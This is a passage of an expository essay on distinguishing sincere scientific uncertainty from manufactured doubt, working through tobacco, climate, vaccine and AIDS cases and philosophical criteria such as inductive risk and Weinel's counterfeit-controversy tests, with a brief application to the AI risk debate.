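# How to tell sincere scientific uncertainty from manufactured doubt, with an application to AI risk

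## What manufactured doubt is and why it resembles honest uncertainty

Manufactured doubt about a harm is doubt that someone produces or amplifies beyond what the evidence warrants, to protect an interest. Sincere uncertainty is doubt that a speaker holds because of the evidence and would give up if the evidence changed. Both are expressed in the same phrases, such as "the link is unproven," "the studies have flaws" and "we need more research." Makers of cigarettes, fuels and chemicals have used those phrases to delay regulation. Scientists with no stake also use them routinely, usually because they are true.

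### How cigarette makers came to trade in doubt

Lung cancer was almost unknown as a cause of death in 1900. By 1935 it killed an estimated 4,000 people a year in the United States, and by 1945 nearly three times as many. Yearly cigarette consumption per person rose from about 49 in 1900 to more than 3,000 in 1950. The medical historian Allan Brandt gave these figures in *Written Direct*, his testimony in the US government's suit against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers. He also noted that physicians of the time took other explanations for the rise in deaths seriously, including better diagnosis, longer lives, and the spread of cars and asphalt roads. Around 1950, several groups of researchers systematically compared lung cancer patients with other people, and cigarettes stood out among the possible causes.

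In mid-December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. PBS's *A Council of War* presents a memo of 24 December in which the firm's staff called the link between smoking and cancer "a serious problem of public relations".

As Brandt recounts in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, John Hill, who ran the firm, and his colleagues dismissed personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted. They instead looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistical methods or had another theory of cancer. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, Hill reasoned that a flat denial would look self-interested and that calling for more science would work better. According to Brandt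 (2007), in *The Cigarette Century*, Hill also recognized that scientists dwell on the limits of their own results as a matter of professional habit, and that a campaign could exploit this habit.

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* ran as an advertisement in 448 newspapers on 4 January 1954. In it, the companies granted that the experimenters were doctors of professional standing. They said they believed their products were harmless, but most of their case was about the science. They said that research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on which was right, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They also promised to fund research through a committee with offices at Hill & Knowlton.

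Fifteen years later, in 1969, someone at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies behind the advertisement, wrote the strategy down in a memo. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* makes an educated guess that the author was Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor. The memo proposed putting editorial text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, calling it the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a means of "establishing a controversy". The company later developed such advertisements for its KOOL brand and tested them on focus groups.

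The surrounding papers make it unclear whether that line was a confession of lying, which is how people tend to quote it. A companion list of objectives treats the belief that smoking causes lung cancer as a "false conviction", and the memo's author hoped that a controversy would let the company put across "the real facts". This may have been pure cynicism, or some of the marketing staff may have believed it. The definition of manufactured doubt does not require lying. A company meets it if it works to enlarge a doubt because the doubt protects its sales, and the doubt goes beyond what the evidence supports.

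Lawsuits and congressional releases made internal documents like these public. In 2009 an appeals court held that the companies had promoted an "open question" in public while they "internally acknowledged as fact that smoking causes disease" (The Washington Times, 2009). When such documents are available, nobody needs a procedure for telling manufactured doubt from sincere uncertainty. During a live dispute they are usually still private, so an outsider has to rely on public evidence.

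### The study of made ignorance

Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. The linguist Iain Boal coined the word in 1992 for Robert Proctor, a historian of science who came to the subject through tobacco and military secrecy. *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) was the first substantial collection of work under that name. In its opening chapter, Proctor sorts ignorance by its origin. Some is just the state everyone starts in, and scientists use it as a prompt for inquiry. Some comes from selective attention, as when European colonisers brought home the bark that treats malaria but ignored the plants that local women used to end pregnancies. Some is a deliberate ploy, and one of Proctor's favourite examples is tobacco. Manufactured doubt is in this last group, so it is only a small part of what agnotologists study. *Ignorance Unmasked* (Proctor and Schiebinger,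 2025) extends the field to guns, meat, deep fakes and the algorithmic spread of misinformation.

The best-known history of manufactured doubt is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. It covers the public arguments over tobacco smoke, acid rain, the pesticide DDT, the ozone hole and global warming. In each case, Oreskes and Conway found that opponents of regulation prolonged the controversy long after scientists had reached a consensus.

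David Michaels faced manufactured doubt as a US energy department official in the Clinton years. He wanted a stricter limit on workers' exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal used in nuclear weapons, and the beryllium industry hired a firm with a long record of defending tobacco to argue that the evidence was too uncertain. He later ran the federal workplace safety agency. His books *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) and *The Triumph of Doubt* (2020) document the consultancies whose business is manufacturing doubt. In American Educator's *Mercenary Science* (2021), he traces what he calls the tobacco playbook through talc, lead, diesel exhaust and head injuries in American football. The tobacco industry may not have been the first, however. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* dates the sugar industry's research foundation to 1943, and the cigarette companies' committee hired that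 foundation's first scientific director.

The literature on manufactured doubt mostly covers disputes in which the harm turned out to be real, so it describes manufactured doubt well but offers less on how often honest doubt looks the same. This bias also affects definitions. *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019), a review of five industry cases, defines manufactured doubt as efforts to obscure the harmful effects of products or actions by manipulating science. That definition works in hindsight, but before anyone knows whether a product is harmful, it is more useful to compare the amount of doubt with the evidence available at the time.

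### Why the wording does not separate them

Nobody can feed toxic compounds to people to learn which doses cause cancer. As Michaels pointed out in Scientific American's *Doubt Is Their Product* (2005), researchers extrapolate from animals, and from exposures that have already happened, and both kinds of study leave gaps. A campaigner can therefore do a great deal without inventing anything. The main objections in the 1954 advertisement had respectable counterparts among people who were honestly trying to find out whether smoking caused cancer, as Brandt's testimony makes clear:

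| Subject of the objection | Cigarette companies, 1954 | Researchers, around 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes | Research indicates many possible causes of lung cancer | Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham: smoking "cannot be the only etiological factor" |
| Statistics | Numerous scientists question whether the statistics are valid | Morton Levin: the previous twenty years of studies lacked adequate samples and proper controls |
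| Laboratory work | The experiments on mice are not conclusive | Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill: laboratory experiments will not readily settle what causes chronic diseases |

Each line in the companies' column is hard to fault, but the companies left out that the researchers had named the gaps and then run studies to close them. Levin went on to report that lung cancer was more than twice as common among people who had smoked cigarettes for twenty-five years as among comparable hospital patients. Doll and Bradford Hill concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer.

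Even a close reading of a campaign's technical work may reveal few faults. Forster, Bowden and colleagues assessed how the tobacco committee reviewed the published epidemiology between 1954 and 1964, and judged its reviews reasonably comprehensive, responsive and unbiased. If they are right, a reader who checked only the committee's summaries of the literature would have found little wrong. Yet critics have described the committee as a public relations front.

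Evarts Graham, a leading surgeon and heavy smoker, is a good example of a sincere doubter. He doubted that cigarettes caused lung cancer because he thought smoke would produce cancer in both lungs more often, a objection that data could help test. With Wynder, then a medical student, he collected smoking histories from 684 lung cancer patients in hospitals around the country and compared them with a control group. In May 1950 they published their conclusion that long, heavy cigarette smoking was probably at least one important factor in the disease. In a 1956 letter, Graham asked whether the evidence wasn't "sufficient to convince anybody with an open mind".

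Clarence Cook Little, the target of much of Graham's exasperation, is harder to classify. He was a distinguished cancer geneticist who had long believed that cancer was hereditary, and he had publicly doubted the smoking link before the tobacco committee made him its scientific director. His doubt was very likely his own. But according to Brandt, he insisted that there was "no proof" throughout his two decades as the industry's leading spokesman on the science. So Little was probably sincere in the everyday sense, but his doubt doesn't meet the definition of sincere uncertainty, because new evidence did not change his mind. The companies that gave him a platform were manufacturing doubt whether he was sincere or not.

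### What each mistake costs

Around 2000, scientific advisers to the US National Toxicology Program considered listing talc containing asbestos-like fibres as a cause of cancer. Companies that mined or used talc hired consultants to question the studies. In American Educator, Michaels quotes an internal memo about the effort: "Time to come up with more confusion!" The program dropped the proposal in 2005. Johnson & Johnson went on selling talc-based baby powder in North America until 2020, and thousands of women have sued the company, alleging that the powder gave them ovarian cancer. Heeding false doubt can lead to years of exposure that a warning might have prevented.

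Michaels's other example, a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, is less clear-cut. Patients on Vioxx had more than twice as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller, naproxen. Either Vioxx was harming people or naproxen was protecting them to a degree that no known drug achieves. Cardiologists with ties to Merck, the manufacturer, chose the second explanation. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks in its four years on the market. Michaels attributes the cardiologists' error to motivated reasoning and does not accuse them of fraud. The error endangered patients even if it was sincere, so the sincerity of a doubt is not by itself a reason to wait. Regulators rarely have certainty and must act on the best evidence available.

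The harm from ignoring honest doubt is harder to see. Suppose that health officials in 1940 had decided that asphalt caused lung cancer and had dismissed everyone who objected as an ally of the road builders. They would have spent their effort on the wrong cause while people went on smoking. Doubt about the early theories led researchers to collect larger samples and use proper controls. An honest sceptic whom others treat as a paid one may also keep quiet the next time they notice a real gap in the evidence.

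### The dispute over AI risk

AI risk here means the possibility of large-scale harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Some people argue that this danger is too uncertain to regulate, others that it is grave and calls for action now, and each side has reason to examine the other's interests. AI companies would bear much of the cost of new rules, but they can also profit from a reputation for building something dangerously powerful, and advocacy groups use alarm to raise money. The Center for Humane Technology, itself an advocacy group, has had Oreskes on its podcast to discuss the tobacco playbook in relation to AI. The comparison is limited because researchers in 1954 could already count lung cancer patients in hospital wards, whereas the worst outcomes in the AI dispute lie in the future, may come from systems that nobody has built yet, and offer no control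 group. Much of the uncertainty about AI is real, but people may still be exploiting it, since Hill's campaign also drew on real gaps in knowledge.

### The steps of the procedure

An outsider can use indicators, which are observable features that are more common in manufactured doubt than in sincere uncertainty, or the reverse. Any one of them can mislead, so the order of the steps matters.

1. Decide what to judge: the claim, the speaker or the campaign.
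2. Check whether the question is still open among experts.
3. Compare what the same speaker says to different audiences.
4. Trace the funding and what it did to the research.
5. Follow the claims over time as evidence arrives.
6. Ask what would settle the question.
7. Combine the indicators into a judgement.

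## Deciding what to judge: the claim, the speaker or the campaign

People who ask whether a doubt is sincere may be asking whether the evidence leaves that much room for doubt, whether the speaker believes what they are saying, or whether somebody is promoting the doubt for some purpose other than finding out the truth. These questions can have different answers. Clarence Cook Little, for example, probably believed what he said about cigarettes, while the cigarette companies that backed him used it to protect their sales.

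### Four combinations

The answers to the first two questions can combine in four ways. A speaker counts as sincere here if they believe what they say. Sincere uncertainty also requires that new evidence could change the speaker's mind.

| | Sincere speaker | Insincere speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Real uncertainty** | A scientific panel on medieval temperatures, 2006 | Cigarette companies on the mouse experiments, 1954 |
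| **Unreal uncertainty** | Thabo Mbeki on the cause of AIDS | Cigarette companies on smoking and disease, after they had privately accepted the link |

In 2006, a US National Academy of Sciences panel assessed what tree rings, corals, ice cores and similar records show about past climates (National Research Council, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years*). The panel had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It had less confidence in estimates for the years 900 to 1600, and very little in estimates for earlier years. It explained that precisely dated records from before 1600 are scarce, and listed the data that would help.

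Mbeki was president of South Africa when he came to doubt that HIV causes AIDS. Furman discusses his case in *The Fight against Doubt*, a review of the 2018 book of that name by the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann. Furman writes that Mbeki suspected mainstream scientists of at least implicit racism. Mbeki gathered a good deal of evidence himself and consulted scientists outside the mainstream. He seems to have been sincere, but Furman puts the resulting avoidable deaths at 330,000.

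Real uncertainty from an insincere speaker is the hardest combination to document, because the speaker is telling the truth. The cigarette companies were right in 1954 that experiments on mice had not settled whether smoking causes disease, but they made the point as part of the campaign that Hill & Knowlton ran for them. The example is imperfect, because some executives may have believed what they said. Later, the companies privately accepted that smoking causes disease but still called the question open in public. They had then moved to the bottom right of the table, although their public statements were much the same.

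An interested party can promote doubt from any of the four boxes. A sincere scientist who points to a real gap is probably the most useful to a campaign, because critics have no lie or error to expose.

### A $10,000 offer

In July 2006 Steven Hayward and Kenneth Green of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, wrote to Steve Schroeder, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, offering him and his colleague Gerald North $10,000 for an essay. It would accompany AEI's critique of the forthcoming fourth major report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In February 2007 the Guardian described the offer as cash for scientists who would dispute the IPCC's findings. CNNMoney's *Exxon linked to climate change pay out* (2007) added that the oil company had given AEI $240,000 in 2005. AEI replied that Exxon's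 yearly gift was less than 1 percent of the institute's budget.

The full letter, which the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy published, is milder than the coverage. Hayward and Green did call the IPCC "resistant to reasonable criticism and dissent", so they were hardly open-minded on the subject. But they asked for a "well-supported" discussion of which parts of climate modelling predict well enough to guide policy, and they did not specify the answer. AEI's president, Christopher DeMuth, told his staff that Hayward and Green had canvassed people with a range of views, and he described Schroeder as favourable to the IPCC's reports. The blogger who defended AEI described Schroeder as a past critic of climate models, and both descriptions may be accurate.

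Outside scientists also disagreed about the offer. Don Wuebbles of the University of Illinois told CNNMoney that the sum was amazing and that a sponsor should not try to supply the answer beforehand. David Karl of the University of Hawaii thought the fee was typical, but it sounded to him too as if AEI wanted a particular outcome.

Schroeder turned the money down. According to ThinkProgress, a liberal news site, he worried that other contributors might say "that we should ignore it, or that it's not our fault". He could vouch for his own honesty but not for how AEI would use his essay. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that at least two scientists had refused, while Green said a third of those approached had accepted. After complaints that it was asking scientists to distort their views, AEI sent new letters to ask for articles on climate policy instead.

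People could not agree on what AEI wanted, even though the letter was public, AEI had explained itself and a recipient had given his reasons. Motives are usually harder to judge than in this case.

### Why motive is a poor test

In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) used the AEI offer to ask what makes dissent harmful. They use "dissent" to mean objecting to a conclusion, especially a widely held one. They described the offer as a reward for results that contradict the IPCC report, which is harsher than the letter warrants. But they did not think AEI's motives were what was wrong with the offer.

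They argued that wanting a particular result cannot be the fault, because scientists want particular results all the time. According to Thomas Kuhn, researchers working within an established framework have a fairly clear idea of how an experiment should turn out. If it turns out differently, they suspect their own work before they suspect the framework, and this helps keep research organised.

A financial or political stake is not enough either. Philip Kitcher has argued that a community of scientists that wants fame or money as well as truth can outperform one that wants only truth. Competition to be first spreads scientists over more lines of research, including unpromising ones that someone ought to check.

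That leaves people who care about money or politics but not at all about truth. Biddle and Leuschner agreed that dissent from such people is plausibly harmful, since nothing stops them from skewing their methods to get the result they want. But some climate sceptics believe what they say, and their dissent can do the same damage. It is also extremely hard to show that a particular scientist has no interest in the truth.

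Biddle and Leuschner concluded that the offer was not necessarily wrong but was likely to attract skewed research, which think tanks would then spread. Their argument depends on AEI paying only for contradiction. Hayward and Green set no such condition, so the case against them is weaker than Biddle and Leuschner suggested, though Karl's impression of the letter's tone gives that case some support.

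### The inductive-risk account

Biddle and Leuschner's alternative starts from inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, weighted by the harm each error would do. No hypothesis is completely certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Concluding that a drug has no serious side effects should require much stronger evidence than concluding that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

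The two errors often hurt different people. Wrongly concluding that a chemical is dangerous loses its makers money (a producer risk, in Biddle and Leuschner's terms), while wrongly concluding that it is safe harms the people exposed to it (a public risk). Every study trades one risk against the other, so leaning towards producers is not in itself bias. Biddle and Leuschner judge bias by the conventional standards that research communities adopt for choices that logic and data leave open, such as the cutoff for statistical significance. On their account, a study is biased if its researchers break such a standard in a way that makes their preferred result more likely. They took this idea from Torsten Wilholt, who had applied it to industry studies of the chemical bisphenol A.

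Dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental, in the sense that it impedes the growth of knowledge, if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The dissenting research guards against producer risks by accepting greater public risks.
4. The people who bear the producer risks are mostly not the people who bear the public risks.

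Dissent that meets all four conditions is harmful. Biddle and Leuschner did not claim that any of the conditions is necessary, so dissent that fails one may still be harmful. None of the conditions depends on what the dissenter believes or wants.

Consequences outside science can matter to the growth of knowledge. Biddle and Leuschner imagined someone publishing shoddy work against Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative. It would have almost no effect, because nobody powerful has money at stake and no legislator would summon physicists to answer it. Climate scientists, however, have had to answer the same bad objections many times, and some may have softened their conclusions to avoid attack. Biddle and Leuschner cited several studies finding that the IPCC had underestimated emissions and sea-level rise, but conceded that nobody had yet established fear of attack as a cause.

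A later critique, *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, treats severe consequences and outside agendas as factors that only enable the harm. It argues that the core of detrimental dissent is skewed science and effective dissemination to the public. This account is easier to use during a live dispute because outsiders can look for both core features.

### The attack on the hockey stick

In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined tree rings and other records into a graph of northern hemisphere temperatures since 1400. In 1999 they extended it back to the year 1000. People called it the hockey stick because of its sharp upturn in the twentieth century, and the IPCC featured it prominently in 2001.

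Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, published two attacks. The first, in 2003, blamed bad data, but they had used an incorrect version of the dataset. The second, in 2005, concerned principal component analysis, a technique that reduces many series of data to a few main patterns. The analyst has to choose a baseline for the series and decide how many patterns to keep. Mann's team centred the tree-ring data on the twentieth century. When McIntyre and McKitrick used the average for 1400 to 1980, the hockey stick vanished, but their rule for how many patterns to keep had excluded the one that showed the warming.

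Biddle and Leuschner thought this violated a very basic standard, that analysts should discard only noise. Wahl and Ammann (2007) support them on the main point. Their re-analysis justified a correction of about 0.05 to 0.10 degrees for the early fifteenth century but left the graph's primary conclusion unchanged. The National Academy of Sciences panel also found that later evidence supported the basic conclusion, though some of its findings favored the critics. The panel had little confidence in the original claim that 1998 was probably the warmest year in a millennium, doubted that any single statistic could capture the graph's uncertainty, and wanted better access to published data.

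The third and fourth conditions fit fairly well. McIntyre and McKitrick's choices made an analyst more likely to find no unusual warming. If that finding is wrong, people in poorer countries and future generations suffer most of the harm, through floods, droughts and rising seas. If the warming isn't real, industries that emit greenhouse gases lose most from acting on it, although Biddle and Leuschner acknowledged that the public in rich countries would lose something too.

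Whether the first condition holds depends on which hypothesis is in question. Biddle and Leuschner meant the hypothesis that humans are changing the climate, and wrongly rejecting that would certainly have severe consequences. But McIntyre and McKitrick attacked a graph of past temperatures. Gerald North, whom AEI approached, chaired the Academy's panel. In his preface for the National Research Council, he denied that the graph was a "clinching argument" for human-caused warming and called it one of many independent lines of research. Wrongly rejecting one line among many need not do much harm, but in this case it became dangerous because politicians treated the graph as a stand-in for the whole case for human-caused warming. Senator James Inhofe, for example, used the 2003 paper to oppose a bill that would have capped emissions.

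In June 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired the House energy committee, wrote to Mann demanding his funding sources, his computer code and an account of his work for the IPCC. Mann needed legal advice to reply and called the process "a major time sink". Barton then commissioned a report from the statistician Edward Wegman and held hearings on it. In the report, Wegman repeated McIntyre and McKitrick's conclusions.

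Mann would have lost the same time whether or not McIntyre and McKitrick believed what they wrote, so Biddle and Leuschner did not need to establish whether the two were sincere. Most of the damage Biddle and Leuschner documented came from what politicians, newspapers and think tanks did with McIntyre and McKitrick's papers. The papers' main claim failed, though parts of the wider criticism had merit.

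### Reliable and early

De Melo-Martín (2023), in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them*, held that any criterion meant to prevent harm must be reliable and must work before the harm happens. People will use an unreliable criterion to condemn good research. She argued that none of the existing proposals meets both requirements.

Industry campaigns are hard to recognize partly because they vary, and an observer who looks only for shoddy dissent will miss some of them. In the 1960s and 1970s the sugar industry paid for research on fat as a cause of heart disease, which drew attention away from sugar. Some historians dispute this account, but if it is right, the industry was helping to build a consensus, and the research was arguably sound. Opioid makers likewise contributed to a medical consensus that understated the risk of addiction.

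Bad motives fail her test because they do not make research unsound and because people hide them. It is also unclear whose motives count when dozens of people produce a study and others use it. The tobacco industry's motives look obvious now, but the documents that revealed them came out long after the damage was done. Some philosophers have proposed outward signs of bad faith instead, such as a financial conflict of interest, appeals to the public that bypass scientists, and criticism with no alternative theory. Honest people also show all of these signs. According to Furman's account of the 2018 book, an evenly applied ban on dissenters with financial stakes would also exclude Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry. People whose expertise scientists do not recognise may have to appeal to the public to be heard.

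She thinks shared standards do no better, because the result depends on how people interpret them. Valuable research fails the criterion under some reasonable interpretations, while the attacks on climate science it was meant to catch pass under others. Everyone agrees, for example, that analysts should keep signal and discard noise, but the two sides in the hockey stick dispute disagreed about which was which.

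Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, which summarises the 2018 book, includes the objections to inductive risk. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, threaten the profits of drug companies. Their dissent is plainly harmful, but it fails the third condition because it does not protect producers at the public's expense. Even in climate science, doubt that helps oil companies hurts makers of alternative energy. Miller points out that such cases cannot refute a set of sufficient conditions, but they do show that the conditions are a poor way to detect harmful dissent.

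Miller's own solution is to condemn dissent on any one of three grounds: an illegitimate political process produced it, it distributes risks unjustly, or it uses unworkable standards of evidence. The last is the most helpful to an outsider. An industry researcher fed ladybirds genetically modified corn, and almost all of them had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. An outsider can see that the second experiment ended too early to show this, even without knowing the researcher's motives.

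Unjust risk is a less useful ground, because people who disagree about the facts will also disagree about the risks. AIDS denialists said that the drugs caused the symptoms, so they saw treatment as the danger. Miller would settle such cases by asking which side's view is best explained by knowledge. But to answer that, the outsider must first work out the state of the evidence, which is what they wanted help with.

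### What a fallible criterion can do

A criterion needs to be more reliable if people use it to block publication or funding than if they only use it to decide which research deserves a closer look. Blocking research by mistake can suppress a true finding, whereas scrutinising it by mistake wastes some reading time and may improve the research's reputation. De Melo-Martín accepts this distinction and agrees that scientists should scrutinise research from sources with a bad record, such as tobacco companies.

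She doubts, however, that scrutiny prevents much harm. Critics spent years exposing the faults of climate scepticism, yet public misperceptions persisted. Scrutiny also takes up scientists' time and gives the suspect work publicity. Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, likewise warns of risks to third parties who watch such exchanges. But if scientists ignore the work, a well-funded campaign can spread it unopposed. Nash's *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, a reply to an earlier paper by de Melo-Martín and Intemann, argues that singling out problematic dissent is sometimes the best option overall because leaving it alone is also dangerous.

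De Melo-Martín's objection is strong against anyone who hopes a test will stop manufactured doubt from doing harm, but weaker against a reader who only wants to know how much weight to give a claim. Such a reader can treat a fallible indicator as a reason to check the claim more closely. But scrutiny can also be used to harass researchers. Barton could have described his letters to Mann as scrutiny, and a demand for ten years of records can exhaust an honest researcher. People should therefore start by checking the published claim and its evidence, and they should check claims they like just as closely.

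### The verdict to aim for

The remaining steps of the procedure are for judging whether a campaign by an interested party makes the doubt look larger than the evidence warrants. An outsider has to judge the claim first, because doubt that matches the evidence available at the time is not manufactured, however selfish the people promoting it. The outsider compares that evidence with the overall impression the campaign gives its audience. By that measure the 1954 advertisement was misleading, even though its individual lines were hard to fault.

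If the doubt is greater than the evidence supports, the next question is whether someone with an interest is producing or enlarging it. This makes purpose relevant again, since manufactured doubt by definition protects an interest. But an organisation's purpose is easier to infer than a person's private belief, because it affects what the organisation funds, whom it addresses and which claims it repeats after others have answered them. We don't have to decide whether the speaker is sincere, though evidence that they say one thing in private and another in public is still one indicator among several.

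The verdict will be a matter of degree. It can justify checking a claim more closely or giving it less weight, but it can't justify silencing anyone. It also doesn't settle which policy to adopt. De Melo-Martín cites a survey in which 77 percent of Germans called climate change a global emergency, while only 44 percent fully agreed that each person is responsible for behaving in a climate-friendly way. Someone who accepts the evidence but opposes a regulation on other grounds is not manufacturing doubt.

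In February 2007, a firm judgment of the AEI offer would have been premature. Few people outside AEI could have seen the essays, so it made sense to wait for them and check them against the IPCC report.

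## Checking whether the question is still open among experts

A public argument about a harm can go on for years after experts have stopped arguing about it, so an outsider should find out whether they still disagree before looking closely at any speaker. If the experts no longer disagree, anyone who presents the question as open is giving a false picture, sincerely or not. If they do disagree, somebody may be exaggerating the disagreement, and the later steps help to detect that.

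Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, proposed four criteria for checking whether a question is still open among experts. In his example, he wakes up one morning believing that eating kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and sends a press release to newspapers. They report it, kiwi eaters with lung cancer come forward, and campaigners demand a ban while cancer researchers object. To a newspaper reader, this would look like a scientific controversy. But a government that investigated it would also have to investigate every other risk anyone could imagine, and no budget would cover that.

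### Four questions in order

The criteria form a decision tree. A "yes" leads to the next question, and a single "no" makes the controversy counterfeit, in Weinel's term.

1. Is the claim continuous with existing science? It can be revolutionary, as long as its proponents try to keep as much existing science as they can. In 2000 South Africa's health minister sent provincial health departments a book chapter that blamed HIV on the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA. It fails here.
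2. Does the person who started the controversy have relevant expertise? People can gain it through long practice as well as formal training. Someone who knew many kiwi workers and had watched many of them die of lung cancer would be more credible than Weinel.
3. Has anyone done research that supports the claim? Experiments, theoretical work and systematic observation all count, and people without scientific qualifications can do them.
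4. Are the relevant experts still arguing about it? They may have rejected the claim after a debate, or never thought it worth answering. Either way the question is closed until new evidence, or a new reading of old evidence, reopens it.

Weinel published a revised version in 2019. According to Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, Weinel swapped the last two questions but kept the rule that one failure is enough.

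### Weber, Wakefield and Mbeki

In the early 1990s the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied members of Congress against LIGO, a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars that would use lasers to detect gravitational waves (ripples in space and time). Weber had pioneered the search for these waves with metal bars at room temperature. He said the bars were as sensitive as the largest planned laser instruments, and had published calculations to this effect in 1984. When astronomers saw a supernova in 1987, only two gravitational-wave detectors were running, his own in Maryland and another room-temperature bar in Italy. The two groups reported 12 coincidences between their data and the supernova's emissions. *Physical Review* rejected their paper, but an Italian journal published it. In 1992 Leonid Grishchuk published a refutation of Weber's claims.

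A member of Congress would have seen two published papers by an expert and one by a critic. But physicists had already debated and settled the question at conferences in the 1980s. They had published almost nothing about it because nearly all of them thought Weber was wrong and nothing practical depended on the answer. According to Weinel, Grishchuk's paper was meant for Congress, since physicists had already made up their minds. Weber meets the tests of continuity, expertise and research, but by 1992 physicists were no longer arguing about his claim.

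Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, fails the test on research. In 1998 he said publicly that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism. Weinel gives him the benefit of the doubt on expertise because, although he had trained in adult medicine, he had worked with specialists in children's medicine. His paper in *The Lancet* described 12 children, and the parents of eight reported that behavioural changes had begun within two weeks of the vaccination. Wakefield and his co-authors wrote that they "did not prove an association" between the vaccine and the syndrome they described. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, but anyone who read its discussion section in 1998 could already see that it didn't support his public claim.

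AZT reduces the transmission of HIV from mother to child. On 28 October 1999, Thabo Mbeki told the second chamber of South Africa's parliament that, according to a large scientific literature, the drug was a danger to health, and he urged members to read that literature on the internet. His interest had begun with a manuscript by a lawyer, Anthony Brink, who set out only the risks. According to a scientist whom Weinel interviewed, Mbeki briefly consulted researchers at a medical university but stayed in touch only with those who thought AZT too toxic. Weinel judges that Mbeki fails on expertise, because someone who reads papers in isolation does not learn which ones specialists take seriously. The government provided AZT to reduce mother-to-child transmission only after courts forced it to in 2003.

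Mbeki's lack of expertise seems a weak ground for that verdict, because a president with no training can still repeat a real dispute among toxicologists. Weinel's search of the literature is better evidence. He found only one peer-reviewed paper that concluded that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, and it came out after the speech. The small network of AIDS dissenters whose material Mbeki read had lost their argument years before. Mbeki therefore also fails the test of whether experts were still arguing about the question, and that failure would have counted just as much against a trained pharmacologist.

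### Should one failure settle it?

Weinel's rule is strict because he thinks a genuine scientific controversy needs all four features. If three were enough, the dispute over Weber's claims would have counted as genuine, and Congress might have held up LIGO over a question physicists had already settled. The rule guards against false alarms as well as false reassurance. The kiwi, MMR and AZT claims all exaggerated a danger.

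Weinel says that a counterfeit claim may still turn out to be true. Calling it counterfeit means only that governments should not base policy on it for now, and scientists can go on studying it. He even supported more research on the link that Wakefield suspected, if a funder thought it worthwhile.

Still, the rule can hurt outsiders who turn out to be right. For long periods, physicists did not regard the foundations of quantum theory as a respectable subject, and journals wrongly dismissed work by David Bohm and others. *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) cites one historian as saying that research in this area later proved valuable to quantum computing and cryptography. A funding agency that used Weinel's tree might have turned that research down because so few physicists thought the question worth arguing about. Gradowski (2024) describes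 the paradox that scientists have to discount fringe theories to protect established knowledge but also need some of them for innovation.

Neglecting quantum foundations probably harmed nobody's health, but wrongly dismissing an early warning about a chemical would leave people exposed to it. It therefore seems better to treat a failure on continuity, expertise or research as a reason for suspicion, and to call a question closed only when the relevant experts have stopped arguing about it.

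### What outsiders can't see

Unfortunately, whether experts are still arguing is also the hardest thing for an outsider to find out. When physicists announced in 2016 that they had detected gravitational waves, fringe critics posted alternative accounts within days, including at least two full papers. Mainstream physicists mostly ignored them. Collins and colleagues list the reasons gravitational-wave scientists gave for ignoring another paper, which questioned the basis of their work. The scientists had never heard of the journal or the author, the style seemed wrong, and the paper read like a typical crank attack on relativity. These are reasonable shortcuts for people who know the field, but an outsider can't apply them and may take them for snobbery.

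An outsider therefore needs help from people inside the field, preferably several independent ones. It may not be obvious which field to ask. Weinel took his account of expertise from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. A reviewer of their book in American Scientist objected that their account works better for problems where one specialty is clearly relevant than for those where several compete. Several specialties compete over AI risk.

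A campaign with enough money can also pass all four tests. It can hire toxicologists, pay for a study and get it published. When independent scientists reply, the exchange looks like a live argument. Ceccarelli (2010) explains in *Controversy Over Uncertainty* that scientists find this hard to counter because journalists, courts and legislators expect to hear two sides. Scientists who refuse to debate look dogmatic, while those who agree suggest that the two sides are equally strong. She cites sociologists who found that such campaigns can succeed even when the most prestigious scientific organisations state emphatically that there is a consensus.

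The cigarette companies would probably have passed Weinel's test in 1954, when the science was still in dispute and they had the geneticist Clarence Cook Little on their side. But they were exaggerating the dispute even then, so a group can pass the test and still be manufacturing doubt.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

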